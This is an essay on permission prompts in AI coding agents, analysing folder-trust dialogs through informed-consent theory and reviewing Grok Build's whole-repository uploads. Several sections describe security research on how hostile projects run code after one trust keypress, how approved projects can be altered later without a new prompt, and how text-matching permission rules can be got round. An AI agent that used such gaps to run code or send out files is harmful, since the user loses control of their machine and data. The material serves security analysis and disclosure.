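# Permission Prompts for AI Agents: Do Users Understand What They Approve?

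## What agents ask permission for, and what informed consent requires

A permission prompt is a question a program displays before taking an action, so that the user can allow or refuse it. Mobile phones show one before an app first uses the camera. AI agents that work on a person's own computer now show them too, and the user's answers determine much of what the agent may do. The prompts are short and tend to interrupt other work, but an approval can allow much more than the screen has room to describe. Whether people understand what they have approved depends partly on how the agents work and partly on what should count as informed consent.

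*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that connects a language model to other software so that it can call and execute external tools. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, read files, run commands and edit code on the user's behalf. The model only produces text. When that text specifies a tool call, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read those, edit them and run the tests again. One request can set off dozens of steps, and the user does not know in advance what they will be.

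A coding agent normally runs under its user's own account, so its commands have the same rights as commands the user types. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* warns, "A shell command can do anything your user account can do", and its examples include deleting files, pushing code and making network requests. The account can usually also open the private keys that log in to servers, the passwords in a project's configuration files, and files in neighbouring folders. A sandbox, which is an enforced limit on the files and network addresses a program can reach, would narrow this access. A permission prompt leaves the access unchanged but lets the user decide before the agent acts. In Claude Code's manual mode, Anthropic describes even the boundary of the working folder as a prompt, and a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the account can.

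### One session, step by step

A session begins when the user starts the agent in a folder. If the folder is new to the program, the folder-trust dialog asks whether the user trusts it. Copilot CLI lets the user trust the folder for the current session only or for all future sessions too. According to GitHub, users who choose the second option are not asked again about that folder. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, if the user starts anywhere inside a repository (a project folder whose history the tool git records), trust covers the whole repository but not other repositories nested inside it. Outside a repository, trust covers the starting folder and everything below it.

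Accepting also activates settings that came with the folder, such as pre-approved commands and extra directories, which Claude Code does not apply until then. The dialog therefore guards against a hostile folder, such as a downloaded project whose settings would run an attacker's commands. It does not address where the user's own files may go.

The user then types a task, and the agent starts by reading files. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files in the starting folder and run common commands that list, print or search files without further approval. Copilot CLI also allows reading and searching automatically. So the user sees no prompt when the agent opens a particular file.

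Prompts appear when the agent is about to edit a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's sample per-action prompt has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and four possible answers. The user can refuse or approve the command once. The other two answers approve it and also determine how later requests are handled, either by stopping further questions about commands of that form or by handing later decisions to automated review.

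Choosing "Don't ask again" creates a standing rule, which is a saved instruction for a class of actions. Claude Code normally saves a shell command rule for the whole repository and applies it in every later session there, while an approval of file edits lapses when the session ends. Users can also write their own rules to allow, refuse or require a prompt for actions. These rules match the text of a command, which is a poor guide to its effect. For example, a rule that allows everything beginning with `devbox run`, a tool that launches other programs, also allows `devbox run` followed by a command to delete the current folder. A rule against reading a secrets file blocks the agent's own reading tool and the usual commands for printing files, but not a Python script that opens the file.

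Some users turn off most permission prompts by running the agent in bypass mode. The agent then asks only in a few cases, such as before running a recognised command to delete the home directory. In GitHub's Copilot CLI, the option for this is named `--yolo`. Anthropic's Claude Code shows a warning only the first time someone starts it in this mode, and the user accepts responsibility there. Both companies advise using the mode only in isolated environments.

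Automated review replaces the user's judgment with a model's. In Claude Code's version, auto mode, the program first applies the user's rules, then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the folder. The first read outside the folder triggers a prompt. A second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else. By default, it blocks sending sensitive data to outside addresses, for instance, but lets the agent read a file of credentials and send them to the service they belong to. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program resumes prompting the user. Auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions. A new user may therefore see few prompts for individual actions after answering the folder-trust dialog, which makes that first answer more important.

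### Four things one "yes" can cover

Reading a file is, in itself, a local event. The program opens something on the disk, as a text editor would.

Running code is harder to judge from a prompt, because the prompt shows a command whose effect may depend on a file the user has never opened. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Similarly, `npm test` runs whatever the project has defined as its tests.

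The models behind most coding agents run on the provider's servers, so letting the model read a file means sending what it reads to the provider. File contents and command outputs enter the model's context window, the text it has in front of it at each step, and Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that Claude Code sends data over the network to reach the model. A program the agent runs can read data without that data being sent to the provider. For example, a test program may go through a customer database on the disk and print only "12 passed", and then only that output is sent. A model that runs on the user's own machine could read the whole folder and send nothing.

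The provider may also store the data it receives, on terms that depend on the account. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data from consumer accounts for 30 days, or for five years if the user lets the company use it to improve models. The standard period for business customers is also 30 days. Some organisations have a zero-retention arrangement, under which Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after answering the request, according to its *API and data retention*. Claude Code also keeps each session's messages and tool results in an unencrypted file on the user's own disk, for 30 days by default.

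A cloud-based agent's model needs some data to work with, so a user who wants its help cannot sensibly refuse to send anything. But tasks and agents can differ in how much is sent, which files are included, where they go, and how long the recipient keeps them. A small fix may need only three files out of a thousand, but an agent could upload the entire repository, as xAI's Grok Build did, and the user might have given the same "yes" in either case.

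Exfiltration should therefore be defined as the transfer of data off a machine to a place its owner did not knowingly agree to. This can include transfers to the agent's own provider as well as to the outside attackers security researchers often have in mind, such as one who plants instructions in a web page so that the agent sends him passwords. An upload that is ordinary operation for a user who knew about it may be exfiltration for a user who did not.

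Anthropic asks users separately about one kind of data transfer. After a user rates a session, Claude Code may display "Can Anthropic look at your session transcript to help us improve Claude Code?" Nothing is sent unless the user agrees. Claude Code then uploads the transcript, including any source code in it, and Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. The prompt omits the retention period but states the recipient, the material and the purpose in one line, so a short prompt can describe a transfer.

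### The conditions of informed consent

The theory of informed consent comes mostly from medicine, where it replaced the older view that the doctor decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one person agreeing to another's doing something to her *under a certain description*. Encyclopedia.com's article of the same name lists the elements that bioethicists usually require: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consent itself. Opening a folder doesn't call for a signed form as surgery does, but these conditions still help identify what may be missing when a user clicks one of two buttons in a dialog that says only "Do you trust this folder?"

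*Disclosure.* The line describes a folder but not what the agent will do with it, so the user has no description of an act to agree to. How serious that is depends on the standard of disclosure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three that courts have used. Under the professional standard, a doctor must mention what doctors customarily mention, so the one-line dialog might pass if terse dialogs are the custom among software makers. Under the reasonable person standard, a doctor must tell the patient whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and a reasonable user would surely find it pertinent that files will leave the machine. Under the individual standard, disclosure depends on the particular person's aims, so a lawyer with client records in the folder would need to be told more than a student with homework in it.

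A patient who specializes in the disease she has does not need it explained to her. Similarly, many developers already know that a cloud model receives text over the network, but they cannot infer from this how many files the agent will send or how long the provider will keep them.

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, distinguish understanding *that* one is authorising something from understanding *what* one is authorising. A user who presses Enter to get past what he takes for a start-up screen doesn't know that he is authorising anything. Another user may know that she is granting permission but believe that it covers only edits on her own disk, when it covers more.

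Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, set a deliberately low bar for consent. In their view, a person need only understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party is asking. They test this on a patient, Vincent, whose doctor asks to insert a needle into his arm. He pictures a thin syringe, but she means a much wider biopsy needle, which he would have refused. The consent form described the needle accurately, and he could have looked at it beforehand but did not. Millum and Bromwich argue that communication succeeds only when both parties have the same sub-category of needle in mind. A request to "work with the files in this folder" can be misunderstood in a similar way. The user may picture the agent opening only the few files it needs, while the provider means the whole folder. Even on this undemanding account,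 it is doubtful that the user's "yes" covers the other files.

A provider can argue that it published the facts and the user chose not to read them. Some philosophers hold that consent is valid if the person had a fair opportunity to understand, whether or not they took it. This defense is persuasive when the documentation is accurate, short and linked from the dialog. It is much weaker when the facts are spread over several pages, and it fails when the program does something its documentation omits. A provider can't simply move everything into the dialog, because the dialog could become so long that it hinders comprehension, as can happen with medical consent forms that list every serious risk.

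Consent must be voluntary, and users are usually free to refuse. A user who declines to trust a folder loses the agent's help there, which is an ordinary consequence, though an employee whose manager expects her to use the agent is less free to decline. Bundling is a bigger problem, because a user who would accept having files read but not stored for long can't say so with only two buttons.

In this literature, *competence* means the general capacity to make decisions, which nearly every adult user has, not technical skill. A beginner who cannot read a shell command lacks understanding, which an explanation could supply. Explanation cannot remove another limit on consent. Millum and Bromwich define valid consent as waiving a right that the consenting person holds, but a developer who approves a prompt to trust a work folder may be giving permission for access to her employer's code and to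 records about customers who never saw the prompt.

### Not reading, not understanding, not being told

Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish two senses of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation by the person concerned, and the second is effective consent, which satisfies an institution's rules. A click on "yes" is always effective in something like the second sense, because the program proceeds. But it can fall short of autonomous authorisation in ways that are easy to confuse with one another.

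A user may not read the prompt, may misunderstand it (for example, by taking "trust" to be a statement about viruses), or may understand a prompt that omits a fact he would have cared about. Each problem calls for different evidence. An answer within half a second suggests that the user did not read the prompt, but it does not show what he already knew. Researchers can test his understanding by asking him questions afterwards. They can check for omissions by examining the prompt and the documents around it, without studying users. The remedies also differ. A larger warning may get the attention of a user who was not reading, but it does not help a user who was never given the relevant information.

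Users can stop reading prompts because of habituation or approval fatigue. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated prompts can reduce attention through habituation. Approval fatigue is declining scrutiny caused by having to answer many prompts; *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses the related term "consent fatigue". The two often occur together but have different causes. Habituation comes from sameness, so users can stop noticing even a prompt that takes no thought to dismiss. Fatigue comes from the work of deciding, so forty prompts that all look different and all need thought could produce it. Anthropic's documentation suggests saved rules for frequent, safe commands to reduce "prompt fatigue". These rules lower the number of decisions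 but don't change how informative the remaining prompts are.

Both effects apply to per-action prompts. The folder-trust dialog usually appears once per folder, before other prompts in that session can tire the user. But someone who opens a new project every day may have dismissed the same dialog a hundred times.

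## What approving a folder permits, according to documents and security tests

The folder-trust dialog is older than coding agents. It comes from Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, and was added in May 2021, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Update Improves Workspace Trust, Jupyter Functionality* (2021). Users who opened a new folder saw the question "Do you trust the authors of the files in this folder?" Developers of coding agents later adopted the question, along with its assumption that the danger comes from whoever wrote the files.

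### A question about other people's code

Dias (2021), in *Workspace Trust*, explained on behalf of the VS Code team why an editor needs to ask users whether they trust a folder. Developers download a lot of code written by strangers, and an editor can run some of it before they have read it. Building or debugging a project obviously runs its code, but the editor may also load the project's own copy of a linter (a program that checks code for mistakes), which could be malicious. An attacker who gets in this way can use the login tokens on the developer's machine to spread further. The editor cannot determine whether code is malicious or where it came from. Microsoft asks the user, who usually knows where the code came from.

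Microsoft had tried two other designs. At first, each risky feature had its own warning, so users saw several slightly different prompts for one project. The team then opened new folders in Restricted Mode, which turns off features that could run the project's code, and showed a small notification that users could answer when they liked. In testing, people ignored the notification. Some participants in user studies thought they had broken the editor and spent their time trying to fix it. So the team moved the question into a large dialog that appears when a user opens a folder, and let users trust a parent folder and everything inside it so that they would see the dialog less often.

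Not everyone saw the prompt less often. Hafer (2021), a developer with over 200 project folders, complained that it was training him to click "yes" repeatedly. He wrote that he was only trying to open his files, yet VS Code treated each click as a considered judgment. This is one person's complaint, but VS Code does store the same answer whether or not the user has thought about it.

The argument resumed in January 2026, after the security firm Jamf described attackers who sent developers malicious projects, often as part of a supposed job application. Once the developer trusted the folder, VS Code ran the attacker's commands. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that Daniel Imms, of the VS Code team, replied that the dialog was the protection and that at a certain point "it's really on the user" not to dismiss it.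 He also defended keeping the dialog short, saying the team had considered giving more detail but decided it was "probably too much information". One of his critics had used the editor for years without learning exactly what Restricted Mode was.

According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* documentation, VS Code now opens every new folder in Restricted Mode, with a banner and no dialog, until the user chooses to trust it. GitHub (2026) lists this change, which Imms had doubted Microsoft would ever make, among VS Code's June releases. The new design is close to one that failed in Microsoft's tests five years earlier.

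### How Claude Code's wording changed

Claude Code at first asked users, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" In September 2025, Anthropic treated the wording of this question as a security flaw. According to its advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396* (2025), the warning "did not properly document" that choosing "Yes, proceed" would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without asking again. The listing gives the severity as 8.7 out of 10. The title of Corgea's copy, *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning*, also attributes the vulnerability to the warning, and the only fix the advisory mentions is new warning text.

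A later version of the dialog gave a more specific warning about the project's MCP servers, according to Utevsky's *TrustFall*, a report published by the security firm Adversa AI in May 2026. MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers are helper programs that give an agent extra tools, such as access to a database. A project can include a file that defines them, and the dialog warned that this file could execute code. Users could trust everything, trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off, or refuse.

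Version 2.1 replaced this with "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The dialog also states that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". The MCP warning and the middle option are gone, and the highlighted answer is yes, so pressing Enter accepts. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes the same change. Utevsky overstates it when he says the dialog no longer mentions code execution, since the text he quotes still includes the word "execute". The newer wording is adequate on the narrow point that Anthropic conceded in 2025. But users no longer learn that the project may start its own programs, and they can no longer refuse only that part.

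The dialog's wording is probably the same in late 2026. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists Claude Code 2.1.335 in early December, still in the 2.1 series. Anthropic's documentation describes when the dialog appears but does not quote it. Anthropic's change log for early November makes more features require the dialog (an extra folder must now pass its own trust check before it can add plugin sources) but lists no change to its wording.

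### What the project can do after a "yes"

Utevsky tested version 2.1.129 with a project that defined an MCP server and included a settings file approving it. Pressing Enter once on the trust dialog started the server, before the user had typed a request or the model had done anything. The server ran as an ordinary program with the full rights of the user's account, so it could reach well beyond the folder and open outside connections. A user who reads "files here" would probably not expect this, because "here" suggests that access is limited to the folder.

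Accepting a folder can also approve the MCP servers in its project, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for these servers, and a cloned repository cannot approve its own servers while the folder is untrusted. Once the user accepts the folder, however, Claude Code also reads the approvals that came with it, so the separate prompt may never appear. According to the *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), a release of 5 March fixed a bug in which Claude Code silently enabled every MCP server in a project on first run.

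Code in a trusted folder can also run without an MCP server. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports tests of Codex and Claude Code in which a project's code ran after the user had trusted the folder and before the first request. In Codex, the cause was again an MCP server. In Claude Code, it was an ordinary project setting that changed what ran when the program automatically looked up the folder's git history. In both cases, the code ran without the model's involvement or a per-action prompt. Datadog advises treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, and warns that a reviewer who searches only for the well-known kinds of setting will miss others.

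The documentation could also have led users to underestimate the risk of approving a folder. In a version of its security page from mid-2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Code could read files outside the working directory but that writing was "strictly confined to the project scope". By November, Anthropic had revised both statements to explain that, in manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder, but that approved shell commands can reach beyond it.

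Many companies run Claude Code on servers that automatically check proposed code changes. Utevsky found that Claude Code skips the dialog there, because there is no terminal to display it, and starts the project's MCP servers anyway. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Google's own agent, Gemini CLI, instead stops with an error when folder trust is on and no one is present to answer, unless the operator has explicitly told it to trust the folder.

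### Trust that outlasts the folder's contents

A user normally approves a folder once, but its files can change afterwards. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by Mindgard, another security firm, describes a developer who trusted a shared project months ago. Someone with access to the project, or with a colleague's stolen password, changes the settings that start one of its helper programs. When the developer downloads the latest version and opens the agent, the agent runs the new program without asking for approval. Mindgard found this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In Claude Code, it found nine more kinds of project setting with the same weakness.

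It reported the problem to all three companies in February 2026, and all declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Anthropic said that trusting a workspace means trusting its contents as they change, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI objected that asking again after each change could cause approval fatigue, and that users might face overlapping questions if several tools did it.

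Code review catches many bad changes, but the reviewer has to know that one short line in a settings file can start a program, and the person whose machine is at risk may not be the reviewer. None of the wording quoted so far mentions future changes, yet an approval given in January also applies to changes made by a contractor who joins the project in July.

Mindgard replies to OpenAI that these settings rarely change, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. This is plausible, but Mindgard gives no counts. Products that already ask again provide better evidence. Cursor's editor once tied approval to a server's name, so a new command under the same name went unnoticed. The company fixed this within thirteen days of learning about it in 2025. A coding agent from LangChain stores a fingerprint, a short code computed from each approved server's definition. According to LangChain's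 *add enabled project mcp servers*, the agent asks again when the definition changes.

Codex requires a similar review for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points in a session. According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it, but has no such step for MCP servers. Since OpenAI accepts the extra prompt for hooks, prompt fatigue is a weak reason not to add one for MCP servers. The fingerprint covers the hook's definition but not the script it runs, so an attacker who changes only the script can avoid triggering a new review.

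Anthropic makes one exception to lasting trust. When a user starts Claude Code directly in the home directory, which usually contains nearly all of the user's files, Anthropic says acceptance lasts only for that session and the dialog appears again at the next launch.

The table below compares the agents. The middle column is based on Utevsky's comparison for the first four agents, and also on Google's documentation for Gemini CLI. The Codex entries come from Datadog, and the rest of the last column comes from Mindgard.

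| Agent | What the user learns about the project's automatic programs | What happens when their settings change later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The dialog does not mention MCP servers | No new question |
| Gemini CLI | The dialog names each MCP server and lists commands, hooks, skills and changed settings | No new question |
| Cursor CLI | The dialog warns of MCP servers without listing them | Cursor's editor asks again; Mindgard did not test the command-line version |
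| Copilot CLI | The dialog does not mention MCP servers | Mindgard did not test it |
| Codex | A separate screen shows hooks but not MCP servers | A new question for hooks only |

The highlighted answer was yes in all four programs Utevsky compared. Gemini CLI's dialog gives the most information, but Google's documentation says the whole feature is off by default. Both security firms write as if users normally see the dialog, so the documentation may be out of date. If the documentation is accurate, many Gemini CLI users never see the dialog.

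### The dispute over TrustFall

Anthropic reviewed Utevsky's findings and declined them. According to Utevsky, the company reasoned that the trust dialog is the security boundary for everything a project configures, so a user who accepts has consented to the entire configuration, and programs that start afterwards are intended behavior. Anthropic gave a similar answer over GhostApproval, which Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, describes as a case where an approval prompt could misdescribe the edit it asked about. The company has applied its position consistently in one respect, because when a bug allowed a project's code to run before the user accepted, it treated the bug as a flaw and fixed it, as the advisory text in Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536* confirms. Help Net Security asked Anthropic to comment on TrustFall but had received no reply by publication,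 so the company's position is known mostly through its critics.

Utevsky does not object to the boundary. He objects that the dialog gives users too little information to know what they are accepting.

Anthropic has a better case than this may suggest. Anyone who works on a project will eventually run its code, if only through `npm test`, so a user with good reason to trust the project's authors loses little if another of their programs starts a minute earlier. As Dias argued in 2021, the user also has information that the software lacks. It may also be impossible to disclose everything that approval permits. Imms made that point about VS Code, where the effects of trust depend on which extensions the user has installed. Datadog's tests support it, since they showed that an ordinary setting could be used to run code.

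All of this assumes that the user already trusts the folder's authors, but many people open a folder to find out whether they should. Datadog's examples include a take-home exercise for a job interview and a sample application from a new supplier. The applicant knows who sent him the exercise, but not whether the sender is honest. If he read in the dialog that a helper program would start immediately with access to his whole account, and he could continue without it, he might well choose differently. That is enough to make this information pertinent under the reasonable person standard that some courts apply to doctors.

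Anthropic's own choices also make the missing warning harder to defend. If a project's settings try to switch on bypass mode, Claude Code displays a separate red warning with "No, exit" highlighted. Anthropic notes in its settings reference that a shared project file cannot alter the rules for auto mode but can approve all of the project's MCP servers. Anthropic told Utevsky that these settings operate on different surfaces and that the extra warning is an additional layer of defence. That may be true, but the user runs a comparable risk in both cases and gets a separate warning about only one. The users covered by the 2025 advisory had also said yes, and Anthropic still judged that they had not been told enough. The current dialog does at least mention execution, so the remaining dispute is over how specific a warning has to be.

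In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, Anthropic claims that the user gave effective consent, while Utevsky denies that the user gave autonomous authorisation. Both can be right about the same keypress, because accepting the prompt determines what the program will do next but is weaker evidence of what the user had in mind.

Nobody in this dispute has measured how well users understand the dialog. Utevsky writes that whether users make an informed decision is "not a close question", but he tested programs, and neither he nor Mindgard asked users what the dialog meant to them. Their work shows what the dialog omits, though some developers will already know the omitted facts. Adversa AI and Mindgard also sell AI security, and Datadog ends its article by promoting a product that monitors coding agents for malicious behaviour. These commercial interests give little reason to doubt the tests, since the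 vendors disputed how serious the behaviour was, not whether it occurred. But they are a reason for caution about unsupported claims, such as Utevsky's that developers click through prompts of this kind dozens of times a week.

### Would a longer warning help?

Imms's defence of short wording, that people may skip a long text and miss even its main point, also applies to agents. A later section covers research on older security warnings that bears on whether this is true. If it is, pressing Enter isn't good evidence that people consented to everything in the project's configuration, because those who don't read the dialog haven't learned what the configuration contains. A company that uses this defence to keep the text short therefore weakens the claim that pressing Enter shows consent, on which Anthropic's whole position rests.

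A dialog can also give more information without becoming much longer. Gemini CLI scans the folder first and lists only what it finds, so the dialog is longer for projects with more helper programs, which is roughly how it should be. Making "no" the highlighted answer would add no words. Utevsky recommends this for a separate question about MCP servers, and Anthropic already does it for bypass mode. The older Claude Code dialog had room for a warning and a third option, though there is no published evidence on how many people read the warning or chose that option.

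VS Code's June 2026 change depends less on users reading the banner, because those who ignore it stay protected. The change helps people who use agents less, because Microsoft turns agents off in Restricted Mode. These users must trust the folder before they can use an agent, so they are asked when saying "yes" is the only way to continue their work.

### The user's own files

The dispute so far concerns only hostile projects. Suppose instead that a woman starts Claude Code in a folder of contracts she wrote herself. The dialog asks whether this is a project she created, and she can say yes without reading further. No attacker has tampered with the folder, so the dialog has done its job against the threat it was built for. But she still doesn't know which contracts the agent will send to its provider or how long they will stay there. Her answer about whether the folder is safe has no bearing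 on whether the tool is safe to use with it. The tool's safety may even matter most for the folders people trust most readily, since those are their own and often hold their most private material.

Refusing to trust a folder in Gemini CLI or VS Code is meant to protect the user from malicious contents, not to keep the files confidential. After a refusal, Gemini CLI continues in a "safe mode" that ignores the project's settings and custom commands, does not connect to its MCP servers, and asks before running any tool. But Google lists no limit on what the agent may then send to Google's own model, so refusing may not protect confidential files. VS Code switches the agent off, which does keep it away from the files, but Microsoft's stated reason is that a file might contain hidden instructions that mislead the agent.

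Listing the MCP servers, highlighting "no" and asking again after a change, as critics propose, would help a user faced with a malicious project, but would not show the woman with the contracts where her files go either. Gemini CLI's dialog, the most detailed of those compared, describes only what the project contains. An agent could copy her entire folder to its maker's servers, as Grok Build did with whole repositories, without making any statement in these dialogs false.

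## A recorded case: Grok Build's upload of whole repositories

Grok Build is a coding agent from xAI (also called SpaceXAI), Elon Musk's AI company. xAI released version 0.2.93 on 8 July 2026, according to *Grok Build 0.2.93* (2026) on Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks changes to xAI's software. Over the following weekend, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab reported in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026) that this version copied whole repositories to xAI's cloud storage, including files the model had never opened. Musk soon acknowledged that user data had gone to the company and promised to delete it.

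### How the researcher recorded the upload

cereblab ran Grok Build on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login and routed its traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the network and can record what passes. The traffic was encrypted, so the researcher first set the Mac to trust the proxy, which could then decrypt it. The test folders contained made-up passwords and other marker text, different in each file, so any marker in the recordings could have come from only one file.

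The recordings showed data going to xAI through two channels. The model channel carried the conversation with the model, including the contents of files the agent read. The storage channel carried archives to `grok-code-session-traces`, a storage area that xAI rented from Google.

The model channel worked roughly as a user of a cloud agent would expect. When the agent read a file of passwords, the passwords went to xAI unmasked. A copy also went into an archive on the storage channel, which a user would have less reason to expect. In a control run, the researcher told the agent to reply "OK" and read no files, and the marker from an unread file did not appear in the model traffic.

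In the decisive test, cereblab planted a marker in one file of a real project and again told the agent to reply "OK" and open nothing. Grok Build still sent a git bundle, a single file containing a repository's tracked files and their history, and xAI's server accepted it. The researcher unpacked the captured bundle with `git clone` and recovered 47 files, four saved versions of the project, and the unread file with its marker intact. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

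The history can contain things the user has since removed, such as a password that a developer saved in a project and deleted a week later. The Hacker News, a security news site, therefore advised Grok Build users to replace every credential that had ever been in a tracked file.

### Why the model did not choose the files

The researcher also tried folders of 64 MB to 12 GB, filled with random data that does not compress. Only the log of the 12 GB test survives. In that session, the storage channel carried 5.10 GiB (about 5.48 GB) in 73 pieces of roughly 75 MB each, about 27,800 times the 196,705 bytes carried by the model channel. The storage figure is a minimum because cereblab stopped recording while more pieces were still being sent. The test does not show whether all 12 GB would have been uploaded.

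The model receives only what the program sends it, and gigabytes of random data cannot be compressed into 192 KB. So the model cannot have read these files and selected them as relevant to a task. The software around the model packaged the folder and uploaded it.

Other evidence makes it very unlikely that the model started the uploads, though a model could in principle upload a folder without reading it by asking the program to run an upload command. The program contains a component named `xai-data-collector`, which has its own upload code. During the 12 GB test, xAI's server began refusing model requests with a rate-limit error because the account had used up its free quota, yet it accepted 76 more storage requests at or after the first refusal. xAI later stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its own servers.

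The ratio is good evidence of what caused the upload, but it doesn't measure how much more than necessary Grok Build sent in ordinary use. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* describes the 192 KB as what "the coding task required", but the folder contained only random data, and the researcher did not record the prompt. The ratio also depends on the size of the folder, and a bigger one would have produced a bigger ratio. In the first of the two real projects, the whole bundle was only about 152 KB.

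cereblab had at first concluded that the large uploads were failing, because a tool that monitored one process's network use showed less than 1 MB leaving. That was wrong. A separate process did the uploading, and some of the data went straight to Google's addresses. A user who had made the same reasonable check would have been falsely reassured.

### A home directory, and other agents

*xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a user who reported running Grok Build in a home directory and seeing it upload "my SSH keys, my password manager database ...". Unlike the test project uploads, this report has no published recordings to support it.

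A commenter on cereblab's analysis, wetlink, found 339 log entries for snapshots of four repositories that Grok Build had queued for upload. In one session, the "repository" was an entire home directory. The log shows that Grok Build prepared to send the snapshots, but not that xAI received them. *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*, published by the technology news site The Stack, cites two more users who said their logs showed what they believed were private repositories leaving their machines.

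cereblab also tested competing agents, and The Hacker News reports the results. Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini sent none while idle, but it reached a usage quota before finishing a realistic task, so its result is incomplete. All three are cloud tools that still send the files they open.

The comparison suggests that a coding agent can work without copying the whole repository. But it rests on a few recordings of particular versions by one researcher, so it can't support Gergely's broader claim in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that the major competitors "have never violated user trust this way".

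### What each control governed

A user who wanted to keep files private had several controls that might have seemed to help. The simplest was to tell the agent not to read something. The model followed this instruction in the researcher's tests, but the instruction had no effect on the storage channel because the model did not do the uploading.

Another was the account setting "Improve the model". When cereblab turned it off and ran Grok Build again, the program still uploaded the whole repository, and the settings it received from xAI's server still included `trace_upload_enabled: true`. The label was accurate in that the setting governed whether xAI could train on the data, but someone who turned it off to keep code off xAI's servers would have been mistaken.

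After the analysis appeared, xAI directed consumers to the `/privacy` command. cereblab tested this too and found that it changed whether xAI retained data, but not what the program sent. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026), which describes the code at the end of July, likewise lists `/privacy` as separate from the `trace_upload` setting. It is unclear whether users could have found the command before the incident. cereblab says xAI added it afterwards, while Gergely treats it as a hidden command that xAI had not told users about.

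According to wetlink, adding `disable_codebase_upload = true` to Grok Build's configuration file blocked repository uploads even when other settings would have turned them on. Two more entries stopped the archives of session data. wetlink first reported that those two had no effect, then posted a correction explaining that other settings on the test machine had overridden them. Even an experienced user looking for the right settings at first misjudged which ones worked.

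The correction also noted that Grok Build's bundled configuration guide listed the two entries for session data, including `trace_upload`. A very thorough reader could therefore have learned that the program uploaded something. But "trace" suggests a record of a session, and few people would take it to mean a copy of their files and project history. xAI's *Reference*, a later list of settings, includes none of the three entries.

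Per-action prompts offered no protection either, because they cover actions the model requests, and in the "OK" test the model did not need to request any. Grok Build's first prompt in a session highlights the broadest approval by default, "always allow" for all sessions, but even a user who chose "reject" every time would still have had the whole repository uploaded.

### Whether users saw a folder-trust dialog

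The published record does not show whether users of version 0.2.93 saw a folder-trust prompt. xAI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that from version 0.2.66 the prompt appeared before a session "when the feature is enabled". Neither the changelog nor the researcher's analysis establishes whether xAI had enabled the feature by default two weeks later, or how the prompt was worded.

xAI's *Hooks* documentation page explains that a project's hooks cannot run until the user trusts them, and that the same decision covers the project's MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor). Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.62* (2026) dates this single trust decision to 23 June. Like the dialogs in other agents, it addressed the danger of hostile code in someone else's project. The *Hooks* page does not connect trust with sending the user's files to xAI.

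According to xAI, from version 0.2.90 Grok Build no longer asked users whether they trusted their home directory if it was a git repository, as it is for some developers who use git to track their personal settings. A user of version 0.2.93 could therefore have started Grok Build in a folder containing nearly all of their private files without being asked about it. Claude Code asks again each time it is launched in a home directory.

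### xAI's account

On 13 July, the same 0.2.93 program stopped uploading. The Hacker News reports that cereblab tested it six more times and saw no storage requests, and that xAI's server was now sending an instruction to disable codebase uploads. Peter Dedene, a developer, saw the same instruction on his account. This approach stopped the uploads quickly, even for people who had not installed an update. It also meant that xAI could change what left a user's machine without changing anything the user could see. A separate analysis found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99, disabled by the server's setting.

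xAI's first public reply was that customers with zero-retention arrangements never had code or trace data retained. Nothing in the published tests contradicts this, because the researcher used consumer accounts. It is a statement about storage, however, and leaves open whether those customers' repositories also travelled to xAI.

Musk wrote that keeping some data helped the company debug problems and that xAI always respected privacy settings. In a later thread quoted by Willison, xAI added that retention had been on by default in the early beta for users without a zero-retention arrangement, and that "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." That statement is consistent with the evidence if "this choice" means the switch in the configuration file, which worked when wetlink tested it. It is little help to a user who turned off "Improve the model" and thought that was enough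 to prevent uploads.

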